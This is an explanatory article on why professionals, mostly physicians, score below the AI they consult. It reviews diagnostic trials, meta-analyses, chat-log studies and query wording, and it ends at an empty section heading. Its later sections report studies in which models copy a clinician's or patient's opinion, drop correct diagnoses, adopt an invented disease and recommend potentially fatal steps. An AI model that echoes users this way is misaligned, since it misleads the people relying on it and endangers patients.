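# Why AI-assisted professionals underperform the AI they are using

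## Professionals given an AI often score below the AI alone

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. A chatbot is an LLM that people use through a chat window. Many professionals now consult chatbots about their cases. Nearly one in five US physicians use AI to help with diagnosis, according to research cited in Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* (2026). One would naturally expect a professional who gets a good second opinion from an AI to do better than either would alone.

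Researchers test this by comparing professionals without the AI (unassisted), professionals who may consult it (assisted), and the AI answering by itself (AI alone). Assisted professionals usually score higher than unassisted ones, but in a number of trials they score lower than the AI alone, so some of the good answers the AI can produce don't reach the final decision. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and most of it uses vignettes, which are written cases, usually based on real patients, that participants work through.

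### The diagnostic trial of 2023

The best-known example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a study from the end of 2023. It gave 50 US physicians in general specialties, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour each to work through up to six case vignettes. A random half could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models on the market, in addition to their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources. The vignettes came from a collection that researchers first used in the 1990s to test diagnostic computer programs and have never released, so the cases could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

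For each case, the physician filled in a grid with room for three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave 1 point for each plausible candidate. They gave up to 2 points, depending on correctness, for each of the other items: the findings for a candidate, the findings against it, the final diagnosis, and each next step. The score for a case is the percentage of available points earned.

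The median score was 76% for the assisted physicians, 74% for the unassisted physicians and 92% for GPT-4 alone. After adjusting for differences between participants and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with either a useful gain or a small loss.

### How solid is the gap?

The 92% has attracted far more attention than the trial's main result, and it is the weaker of the two findings.

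One reason is that most of the marks go to reasoning that someone has written out in full. The final diagnosis is worth at most 2 points, the same as listing the findings in favour of a single candidate. An LLM easily fills in every box of the grid, while a physician fifty minutes into a one-hour session may well have the right disease in mind and leave a box half empty. On the final diagnosis alone, the assisted group had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer (95% interval 0.7 to 2.8), or 1.9 times if a partly correct diagnosis counts as correct (0.9 to 4.0). Neither figure is statistically significant, but both weakly suggest that the AI helped, so the trial does not show that GPT-4 was useless to the doctors for diagnosis.

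The researchers produced the AI-alone figure by running GPT-4 three times on the cases, with a prompt they had refined over several rounds using published advice on prompt design. The prompt contained the vignette and the questions. The participants had no training in prompting and could type whatever they liked. The 92% is therefore a fair measure of what GPT-4 could do when someone skilled at prompting gave it the whole case, but it doesn't reflect the answers the physicians saw on their screens. Goh and colleagues suggest the prompt as a possible explanation of the gap.

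The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline suggests. The article reports only one test involving the AI alone, which compares GPT-4 with the *unassisted* group and finds a difference of 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. It reports no such test against the physicians with access to GPT-4. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because the medians for GPT-4 alone (92%) and the assisted physicians (76%) also happen to be 16 points apart. For instance, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) states that the model beat both groups by 16 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) is more careful. It calls the model-only comparison exploratory and notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence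 among the doctors as the cause of the small benefit.

Even with these caveats, the gap between the model's score of 92% and its users' 76% is large. Six cases are too few to show whether the true gap is nearer 5 points or 25, so a better check is whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

### More than a hundred other experiments

It does, and there is a condition attached. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They admitted only experiments that reported all three conditions. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' g:

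g = (mean score of the combination − mean score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. A g of −0.5 means that people working with the AI scored half a standard deviation below the baseline.

On average, human-AI teams did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second average combines two opposite results. Teams beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54, 95% interval −0.71 to −0.37).

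One research group tested people on two tasks, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion. When classifying pictures of birds, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

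In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and so had to judge whether the AI was right. They suggest that people who are bad at a task are probably also bad at telling when someone else has done it well. This is a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis did not measure how well participants made that judgment. But it would explain why the problem gets worse as models improve, because people would more often have to accept a better answer that they could not have found themselves.

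Anyone who follows good advice some of the time should score somewhere between their unaided score and the AI's, so it is more informative to compare how much of the available improvement people captured. They captured 14 of a possible 18 points in the hotel task and, going by the medians, 2 of 18 in the diagnostic trial. The diagnostic trial therefore shows the same pattern as the meta-analysis, but the doctors were much worse than the hotel reviewers at using the AI's advice.

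The pooled numbers call for some caution because results vary enormously between experiments. Some participants were doctors and others were online workers doing small paid tasks. The studies predate most work with chatbots, and about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of options. In the few tasks where people produced open-ended content, the human-AI combination scored slightly higher than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (g = 0.19). A diagnostic grid doesn't fit neatly into either type of task, since the physician both picks a disease and writes out an argument.

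Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to search, screen and extract the literature, and had 420 papers by October 2026, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with the AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline, so individual entries may be wrong. A bigger limitation is that only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it. Studies that don't test the AI alone can show that it improves people's results, but not how much better it might have done without them.

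### A trial in which doctors kept up with the model

A second trial, run by the same group at almost the same time as the diagnostic one, had a different result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 physicians on five vignettes about management, meaning what to do for a patient, whether or not the diagnosis is known. Half of them could use GPT-4. The assisted physicians averaged 43.0% and the unassisted 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). The assisted physicians also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, practically the same as the physicians using it.

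GPT-4 scored only about 7 points higher than the unassisted doctors on these treatment cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors could therefore have used it poorly and still scored close to it, so the result doesn't show that they are good at using AI for treatment and bad at using it for diagnosis. The comparison between assisted doctors and GPT-4 is also imprecise. The interval runs from 9 points in the model's favour to 7 points in the doctors', so either could be meaningfully better.

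The scores look low because the marking scheme lists every reasonable point that a panel of experts could think of. In a case printed in the supplement to the management trial, a 72-year-old woman develops short bouts of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after emergency gallbladder surgery. The question of whether to put her on blood thinners is worth 9 points, with 2 for answering yes and 7 for naming considerations such as her own preferences and standard risk scores. The scheme doesn't deduct points for wrong statements, so GPT-4's sample answer loses none for referring to the patient's stage II kidney disease, which the case never mentions.

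Such a scheme favours people who write a lot, so the researchers checked the effect of length. Each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. With length held constant, the advantage of the assisted group fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7), so more than two fifths of the benefit was associated with longer answers. If GPT-4 only padded the doctors' prose, the adjusted figure is the better estimate, but if it helped them include considerations they would otherwise have missed, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement. The check compares only doctors with and without the AI. Nobody has published the same check for the 92% in the diagnostic trial, where the difference in length between a fluent model's answers and a hurried human's is presumably much greater.

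### Newer models move the ceiling

Both trials used GPT-4, and AI alone has become much better since. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview on the same management cases. OpenAI released this model in September 2024, and it works through a problem at length before answering. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without it in the original trial. On the six diagnostic cases, the median was 97% for o1-preview and 92% for GPT-4.

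A jump from 42% to 89% deserves some suspicion. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that two physicians who had not graded the original trial marked the new model's answers with the old scheme. Their marks were then compared with those the original graders had given GPT-4 and the doctors. More generous graders could account for part of the rise, and so could longer answers, which the comparison does not adjust for. These effects probably do not add up to 47 points. The evidence from the diagnostic cases is much weaker. There were only six cases, with one answer to each, so even the gap between o1-preview (97%) and the doctors who had used GPT-4 (76%) was not statistically significant.

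The 89% and 41% scores involve different models, which is a more basic problem with reading the gap as a failure of doctors to use their AI. o1-preview scored 89% alone, while the doctors who scored 41% were using GPT-4. No one has tested a comparable group of physicians with o1-preview on the management cases. The comparison therefore shows how much the AI's own score has improved, but not how close an assisted doctor would now come to it.

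The AI's score alone also depends on the cases it is given. Brodeur and colleagues ran the full version of o1, now an old model, on the records of 76 real emergency patients and had other physicians rate the results blind. At first triage, when the least information is available, o1 gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors. By admission to a ward, the figures were 82%, 79% and 70%, so o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk from 12 points to 3. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 standard vignettes and found them consistently weakest at listing possible diagnoses, and stronger at the final diagnosis and at management. A score in the nineties on six curated cases is therefore not a general measure of how good these systems are.

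The best evidence would come from a trial that used a recent model and compared unassisted professionals, assisted professionals and the AI alone. The nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, published in June 2026, comes closest. They randomised 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, and collected 556 answers to difficult cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three, so length and style did not affect the score. Unassisted participants were correct 37.2% of the time, assisted participants 57.5% and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. Assistance closed about half the gap between unassisted participants and the model. That is far better than in 2023, but assisted participants still scored about 20 points below the model.

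The design removes several of the doubts about the earlier trial. Participants in the assisted group first gave their own answer, then saw a GPT-5 suggestion that the researchers had prepared in advance. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so badly worded questions to the AI could not affect the results. In 178 instances, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The participant ended up with the right diagnosis in 85 of these, but in the other 93 saw the correct answer and still did not give it. Wrong suggestions turned only one of 69 initially correct answers into an incorrect one.

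The unassisted group had no other resources to consult, which exaggerates the assisted group's advantage. The assisted participants also scored only 25.4% before they saw the AI's suggestion, although random assignment should have made them about as good as the unassisted group, which scored 37.2%. They may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. If so, their improvement from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates what the AI added, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate.

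Two other trials with all three conditions had different results. In one, which varied whether doctors saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, both assisted groups again scored somewhat below the AI alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports the other, in which 68 students, not yet professionals, each worked through three cases. With ChatGPT-4o, 77.5% of their leading diagnoses were correct, against 32.4% without it, and the assisted students also did better than the model alone. Three cases are very few, but the result counts against the idea that adding a human must lower a better model's accuracy. It also counts against the explanation that weak performers cannot tell good advice from bad, since students who get a third of the cases right by themselves should then have done badly with the AI. The students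 may have done well because they had fewer settled opinions to defend.

### Where a good answer can get lost

Between the case and the decision there are five steps, and a correct answer can drop out at any of them.

The professional first has to consult the AI. In the diagnostic trial, all 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had used GPT-4 at least once, but they did not have to use it on every case. Second, the professional has to write a query. The researchers' prompt contained the entire vignette, while a later study that coded the physicians' chat logs found queries ranging from whole pasted cases to short searches. Third, the professional receives an answer, which may differ from the one the researchers got if the query was brief. Fourth, the professional has to judge whether the answer is right, usually without any feedback. Finally, a professional who finds the AI's answer plausible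 still has to weigh it against their own and choose one.

The nephrology trial skipped the first two steps and held the third constant, yet more than half of the correctable errors remained uncorrected. Judging and deciding can therefore cause a large loss by themselves, at least when specialists are shown a suggestion they did not ask for. In the diagnostic trial, any of the five steps could have contributed to the loss. The scores don't show which ones did, so one has to look at what the physicians typed.

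## What professionals ask the AI

Professionals sometimes miss a good answer because they never ask the AI for one. In both trials by Goh and colleagues, physicians who had access to GPT-4 did not use it on some cases. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) examined the surviving chat logs. On four of the six diagnostic cases, one or two physicians had typed nothing, and on the management cases, between two and five had.

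That makes at most 8 blank logs on the diagnostic side, against 95 cases in the analysis. Even if GPT-4 had raised all 8 from the unassisted score of 74% to its own 92%, the assisted physicians' average would have risen by only about 1.5 points, against a gap of 16. Non-use therefore explains little of the result in the diagnostic trial. It was more common on the management cases. Doctors interviewed by Siden and colleagues said they relied more on their own experience because they found GPT-4's treatment advice too broad and poorly fitted to the particular patient and hospital.

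### Non-use in real clinics

Volunteers in a one-hour experiment about AI have an unusually strong reason to try it. In ordinary work, rates of use are much lower and vary widely.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED, an advice system built on several LLMs, in a hospital emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinicians' use fell from 68% to 30% over the four-week study. Use also fell within each shift, with each additional hour on duty cutting the odds that a physician would open the system by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about a fifth four hours later.

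Bad advice is an unlikely cause, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if the department filled up during the day and doctors were busy rather than especially tired. Neither explanation accounts well for the decline from week to week, which looks more like novelty wearing off. The doctors may also have noticed that the system wasn't saving them time. Patients stayed in the unit an average of 4.9 hours with or without SHAKED.

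Usage rose instead in a much larger set of logs from Kenya. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examined 258,106 visits to 16 primary care clinics between February and October 2024. The clinics' record system had a button that sent the notes of the current visit to GPT-4 and returned comments. Clinicians pressed it in 21.7% of visits overall, but the monthly rate rose from 4% to 47%. The clinics had designated staff to promote the tool and had added a shorter form of the answer after clinicians complained about length. So usage doesn't have to decline, though even at its peak more than half of the visits went ahead without the AI.

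Clinicians in Kenya tended to skip the button for consulting the AI when a case looked familiar. This does no harm when the diagnosis is right, as with a simple sore throat. But a confident misdiagnosis also looks familiar to the clinician making it, so clinicians who ask only when unsure get no help with the errors they don't suspect. Obong'o and colleagues warn of "overconfidence-related underutilisation" and suggest that designers look for alternatives to a tool that clinicians must call up themselves. Their logs don't show how many of the visits without AI contained a mistake, so the size of the problem is unknown.

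### The search-engine explanation

Physicians in the diagnostic trial rarely left GPT-4 unused, so most of the trial's gap must come from cases in which they consulted it. The best-known explanation is that they asked it the wrong kind of question. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and computer scientist who worked on the trial, read the chat logs afterwards and told the New York Times that the doctors "were treating it like a search engine for directed questions", according to Medical Brief's *AI chatbots outstrip doctors in diagnoses*. They asked, for instance, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer, or what could cause eye pain. Chen said that only a fraction of them realised they could paste in the entire case and ask for a complete answer.

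Asking a chatbot short, narrow questions could make a doctor's diagnosis less accurate in two ways. First, the chatbot has only the information about the patient that the doctor types. A doctor who types three facts out of thirty has already decided which facts matter, usually with a diagnosis in mind. Facts that don't fit that diagnosis are the most likely to look irrelevant, but they are also the ones that could have overturned it. Second, a question about one disease tends to get an answer about that disease, so it is unlikely to bring up the right diagnosis if the doctor hasn't already thought of it.

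One of the trial's six cases is public, so we can see how this would work. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. They gave him the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours after the procedure. He feels feverish and tired. Blood tests show new anaemia and a build-up of waste products that his kidneys should have cleared. He had heart bypass surgery ten years ago. The full vignette also includes the physical examination and the laboratory results.

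The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism. A catheter can easily dislodge fragments of cholesterol from the plaque on an artery wall, and these block smaller vessels downstream. Here they have reached the kidneys and legs.

Suppose a doctor reads the case and suspects internal bleeding, which is reasonable given the blood thinner, back pain and anaemia. The doctor asks the chatbot, "Can heparin cause bleeding behind the abdomen?" The chatbot replies that it can, and that back pain and anaemia are typical signs. This is true, but it makes the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis. A second doctor asks what causes buttock and calf pain on walking in an elderly man. The chatbot will probably list narrowed leg arteries and a narrowed spinal canal, which are good answers to the question but don't explain the patient's kidney problems.

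A doctor who pastes in the whole vignette and asks for the three likeliest diagnoses gives the chatbot the procedure, the timing, the leg pain and the kidney failure together. That combination is what points to cholesterol embolism. How much it matters can be put in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. For two competing diagnoses, and facts that are independent of one another given the diagnosis:

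odds after the facts = odds before × likelihood ratio of fact 1 × likelihood ratio of fact 2 × …

A fact's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the fact is under one diagnosis than under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that narrowed leg arteries cause such pain 200 times as often as cholesterol embolism does. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio in favour of cholesterol embolism is 50 for onset within days of an arterial procedure and 20 for new kidney failure. If the query includes both facts, the odds are 1/200 × 50 × 20, or 5 to 1 in favour of cholesterol embolism. If it omits both, the odds are 200 to 1 against. An LLM doesn't literally run this calculation, but even a perfect diagnostician who saw only the query without these facts would have to answer "narrowed arteries".

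The example also shows when a short query is harmless. If a doctor asks what causes kidney failure after a balloon procedure, the question includes the two most informative facts, and the AI may well suggest cholesterol embolism. A doctor who already has the diagnosis loses nothing by asking only which test would confirm it. Narrow questions do harm mainly when people have misjudged the problem, and those people can't tell that they have.

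Part of this mechanism has experimental support, though from the general public and not from doctors. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rate their beliefs about it, and write a search query. People who thought it was healthy tended to search for benefits, and people who thought it was unhealthy tended to search for risks. The correlation was modest (r = 0.34), and only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they already believed.

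In another of their experiments, the researchers randomly assigned one-sided queries to 774 people, who then read answers from ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Readers' opinions on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear power differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the query, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. Because the assignment was random, the query itself caused the difference. But the experiment measured opinion, not accuracy, and a layperson reading about crime rates has less to check an answer against than a physician with a patient's blood results.

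### What physicians actually typed

Chen's account is one expert's impression of the logs. Siden and colleagues, including Chen, set out to test it. They expected physicians who gave the chatbot more of the case to score higher.

Researchers began by having 22 physicians work through three vignettes with GPT-4 and interviewing them afterward, all between May and July 2024. From the interviews they derived four input types, which differ in how much of the case the user gives the chatbot.

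| Input type | What the physician enters | Interviewed physicians who used it at least once | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole vignette | 15 | Fastest method; a fuller input should give a fuller answer |
| Selective copy-paster | Chosen sections | 6 | Focus on the useful parts; worry that a long text would overwhelm the chatbot |
| Summarizer | A summary in their own words | 4 | Leave out noise; avoid handing over all of the thinking |
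| Searcher | A query of one sentence at most | 7 | Habit from search engines; a short answer to a specific question |

The numbers add up to more than 22 because nine physicians tried more than one approach. Some who were new to chatbots discovered along the way that they could paste in a long text, which fits Chen's impression that many doctors didn't know this. One physician who had tried both summarizing and pasting noticed the filtering problem directly, because the chatbot picked up details that the summary had glossed over. But physicians often searched when they already knew how they were going to answer and needed only a few specifics, so a short query was a reasonable choice.

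The researchers then analyzed logs from the two trials, covering 95 diagnostic cases by 22 participants and 158 management cases by 42 participants. At least two physicians coded each case, and a third settled disagreements. Participants rarely used several approaches on one case, but when they did, the coders recorded the one with the most content.

Copy-pasting and searching were the two most common types of input. Chen's description was therefore only partly right, because searching was widespread but pasting in the whole case was also common. More importantly, Siden and colleagues found no input type associated with higher scores on either the diagnostic or the management cases, and physicians who pasted in everything did no better than those who typed one-line questions.

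### How much the null result rules out

The study can't rule out that the wording of the query matters, for several reasons. The most serious is that physicians chose their own input type.

The statistical model accounted for differences in participants' ability and cases' overall difficulty, but not for a particular doctor finding a particular case hard. Suppose one doctor recognises the disease at once, searches for a single detail and scores 80%. Another is baffled by the same case, pastes in the whole vignette and also scores 80%, but would have scored 65% alone. Searching and pasting look equally good in the data, even though pasting raised the second doctor's score by 15 points. If doctors give the AI more of the case when they find it harder, the analysis can miss a real benefit.

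The sample is also small for comparing four types. In the diagnostic trial, the middle half of the assisted scores ran from 66% to 87%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 16 points. If each of the two common types had about 35 cases, chance could shift the difference between their average scores by 7 points in either direction. Adding the management cases narrows that margin, but the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of a few points for pasting.

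Prompt style is what the user tells the chatbot to do with the text. The researchers wanted to code this too, but gave up because physicians mixed styles within a case and it was often unclear whether they were giving an instruction at all. Two people who paste the same vignette may get quite different help if one adds nothing and the other asks for three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. GPT-4 scored its 92% with the second kind of prompt.

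Finally, Siden and colleagues knew what the physicians entered and what they eventually submitted, but did not examine the chatbot's replies. It is therefore unclear whether the pasters got better answers from GPT-4 than the searchers did. The remedy depends on whether they did and then lost the advantage, or whether the amount of input made little difference to GPT-4's answers.

Still, the logs don't fit the popular view that doctors only need to learn to paste in the case. If narrow questions explained the whole gap, the physicians who pasted should have scored close to 92%, whatever their reason for pasting. But the assisted group's median was 76%, pasting was one of its two most common approaches, and the pasters did not stand out. Most of the gap remained even though they had given GPT-4 essentially the same facts as the researchers had. Prompt style could explain some of the remaining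 gap, and so could the scoring grid, which rewards filling in every box.

### A full case with a narrow question

The four input types describe only how much text a professional enters, not how broad the question is. A doctor can paste in ten paragraphs and then ask for the dose of one drug.

In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians think aloud while working through two complicated cases of transplant patients with severe infections, with access to an LLM. In 82% of the encounters, the clinicians gave the model rich detail about the patient. Yet in 86% they used it to look up facts, such as guidelines, doses and contraindications, rather than to help weigh a diagnosis or a plan. In 70% they only scanned the reply for the item they wanted.

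One participant talked through a complete antibiotic plan, then asked the model only how to dose one of the drugs, vancomycin, for a patient with weak kidneys. The answer ran to several paragraphs and included alternative treatments, which a search engine would not have offered unasked. The alternatives were of no use because the clinician intended to read only as far as the dose, and stopped there.

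Several of these clinicians said that the model was capable of deeper analysis and that they were holding it back on purpose. "I'm deliberately keeping it focused, because otherwise it gives me too much," one of them explained. Another didn't want it to drive the reasoning unless asked. Some doctors evidently know they can ask for more and would rather not, so Chen's explanation that doctors don't realise this doesn't fit them. Telling them about copy and paste won't change much.

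The percentages are rough because they come from about two dozen encounters, with 12 people working through two cases each. The researchers also instructed five participants to write a note to a specialist and use it as their prompt for part of one case, which may have raised the figure for rich detail. Both cases centred on choosing treatment, which normally involves looking up doses. The researchers did not score the clinicians' decisions, so the study does not show whether the narrow questions made those decisions worse.

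The Kenyan logs show signs of the same habit on a far larger scale. The software sent the notes automatically, so clinicians couldn't leave out facts that were in the record, but they still chose among several ready-made requests. One of these, used in 23% of the 75,519 exchanges, was for a treatment plan for whatever diagnosis the clinician had entered, without comment on the rest of the care. The requests for broader feedback came in a long and a short version, and clinicians picked the short one about four times as often.

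### When only the input changes

The main weakness of the Siden study is self-selection. An experiment can avoid this by varying what the AI receives and holding everything else fixed, and researchers have done this with AI systems working alone.

One such test is *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right diagnosis in 69% of cases when it had the full information and in 35% when it had to ask for the facts. Most of the other models were at least twice as accurate with full information. The models chose the questions, so the test doesn't simulate a doctor's short query, but it does show how much missing facts reduce diagnostic accuracy. It also suggests that a chatbot can't be relied on to ask for the right details when a query leaves them out.

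More text does not always help, however. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) gave models four versions of the same 1,053 hospital cases and asked them to choose the correct diagnosis group from 50. The shortest version contained only the patient's sex and main complaint. Adding the vital signs and earlier medical history that staff knew on arrival improved accuracy by only 0.2 points (interval −2.2 to 2.8). Accuracy was 13.2 points higher with a case summary of the kind benchmarks use than with a narrative of the facts known on arrival. The same model wrote both under the same instruction.

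Those two narratives differ because one was written with hindsight. People who write up a case after the diagnosis is known tend to keep the facts that point to it. Vignettes based on real patients are also written by people who knew the diagnosis, so a physician who pastes one into an AI may be giving it facts that someone has already selected well. At the bedside, nobody has made that selection yet. Pasting in the notes from a patient's first hour could therefore help much less than pasting in a polished vignette, and the AI-alone scores from vignette trials may be too high for the same reason.

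None of this involves a human user. The closest study that does is *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), though its participants were paid online workers, not professionals. They answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement with a chatbot's help, wording their messages however they liked. *ChatBench* also tested the model alone by giving it each question 50 times, with the full text and all the answer options. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, the same pattern as in the medical trials.

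Chang and colleagues then took the questions that GPT-4o got right all 50 times by itself, and looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user still ended up with the wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them. It had given a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so in nearly two thirds of these conversations the user had no correct advice to reject. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real message did not closely copy the question. Often the user asked a related but different question, with a crucial piece of information missing.

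This is the strongest evidence that a poorly asked question can keep the user from getting the right answer, but it comes from lay users and probably overstates the problem for professionals. Physicians spend much of their training learning which facts matter, and a clinical summary that omits one symptom is often still solvable, unlike a mathematics problem that omits a number. The conversations also include only failures. Without the same count for conversations that ended well, it is hard to say how much a loosely worded first message raises the risk.

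Users' own wording sometimes helped, too. Some users correctly answered questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong by itself, and in 49% of those conversations GPT-4o had supplied the right answer. A person who breaks a problem into parts or approaches it differently can get better answers from a model than the standard prompt does.

Two experiments would fill most of the remaining gap in the evidence. One would randomly assign physicians to write short queries or paste in the full case, so that the comparison isn't skewed if baffled doctors paste more. The other would need no new participants, because the logs of the two GPT-4 trials already contain the physicians' messages and the chatbot's replies. Blinded graders could mark those replies with the same scheme that produced the 92%. If the replies to physicians who copy-pasted scored near 90%, their questions would explain little of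 the underperformance, at least in that group.

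## How the first opinion anchors the second

A message to a chatbot often contains an opinion as well as facts. If a doctor writes "I think this is internal bleeding, what else should I consider?", the stated diagnosis can change the chatbot's reply. Psychologists call this effect of a first opinion on later judgements anchoring. The doctor and the chatbot can each anchor the other by answering first.

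### The doctor's opinion changes the model's answer

The largest test of the doctor's effect on the model is *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). It used 61 difficult real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them with expert doctors' reasoning, and cut each one off before that reasoning began. It tested 21 variants of eight models. Most variants of the same model differ only in how much the model reasons before it answers.

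Each variant answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions. In one it received only the case, and in another it also received an expert opinion, a list of possible diagnoses and next steps taken from the published discussion. That list always included the correct diagnosis. In the third condition it received the case with a misleading opinion, which the researchers made by deleting the correct diagnosis from the expert list and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. Prompts with an opinion also included an instruction to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

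The models mimicked the clinician. When they saw only the case, 65.8% of runs shared three or more diagnoses with the expert list, which is unsurprising because good diagnosticians tend to think of the same diseases. When the models had also seen the list, the figure rose to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this increase content steering, meaning that the model adopts diagnoses or plans from the prompt that it would not have produced alone.

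On average, the expert opinion raised the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading opinion lowered it by 5.4 points. The effect of the misleading opinion varied greatly between models.

| Model | Change in runs listing the correct diagnosis after a misleading opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | −11.7 |
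| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all variants | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both variants | −0.7 and +0.2 |

The misleading opinion left out the correct diagnosis without giving any argument against it, and that was enough to make GPT-4o drop the right answer in almost 30% of runs. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had to list three to seven diagnoses, so each one it copied from the opinion left less room for its own.

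All these models date from 2024 and 2025. The table suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, and GPT-4o, which did worst, is the model most closely related to the GPT-4 that doctors used in the early trials. But susceptible models were still easy to find in 2026. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models diagnose a simulated patient who held beliefs of varying strength about the illness. In one example, the patient insisted on "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. Gemma 3, a small open model, had ranked the right diagnosis first but replaced it with Vorliera syndrome within one turn.

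### Why steering is hard to notice

Suppose a doctor pastes the whole vignette of the man with cholesterol embolism into a chatbot and adds that the most likely explanations are internal bleeding, narrowed leg arteries and a narrowed spinal canal. The chatbot replies with those three and one more, giving sensible reasons for each. Some of the agreement arises because the doctor supplied the list, so treating it as independent support counts the same opinion twice. But to the doctor, the reply looks like it came from a colleague who examined the case separately and reached nearly the same conclusions, which would be good evidence that the list is right.

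A user can't tell from the reply which items the model would have listed if the user hadn't given an opinion first. This makes content steering different from ordinary flattery. Users can notice when a chatbot praises an idea and discount the praise, but a diagnosis copied from the user comes with a new argument and looks like analysis.

Real doctors' opinions have the same effect as constructed ones. Lopez and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with answers that clinicians had written in an earlier trial on the six vignettes from the 2023 diagnostic study. The share of runs in which GPT-4o's list matched three or more of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% without the clinician's answer to 79.4% with it. So about nine in ten of the runs that matched this closely with the clinician's answer would not have done so without it.

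Models also repeated dangerous plans. Clinicians rated how much each misleading next step could harm the patient. Of the steps they judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o recommended 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning recommended 11%. These figures count a step even if the model recommended it only once in 20 runs, so they overstate how often a doctor would see such a recommendation in one conversation.

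### How much of the gain is only an echo?

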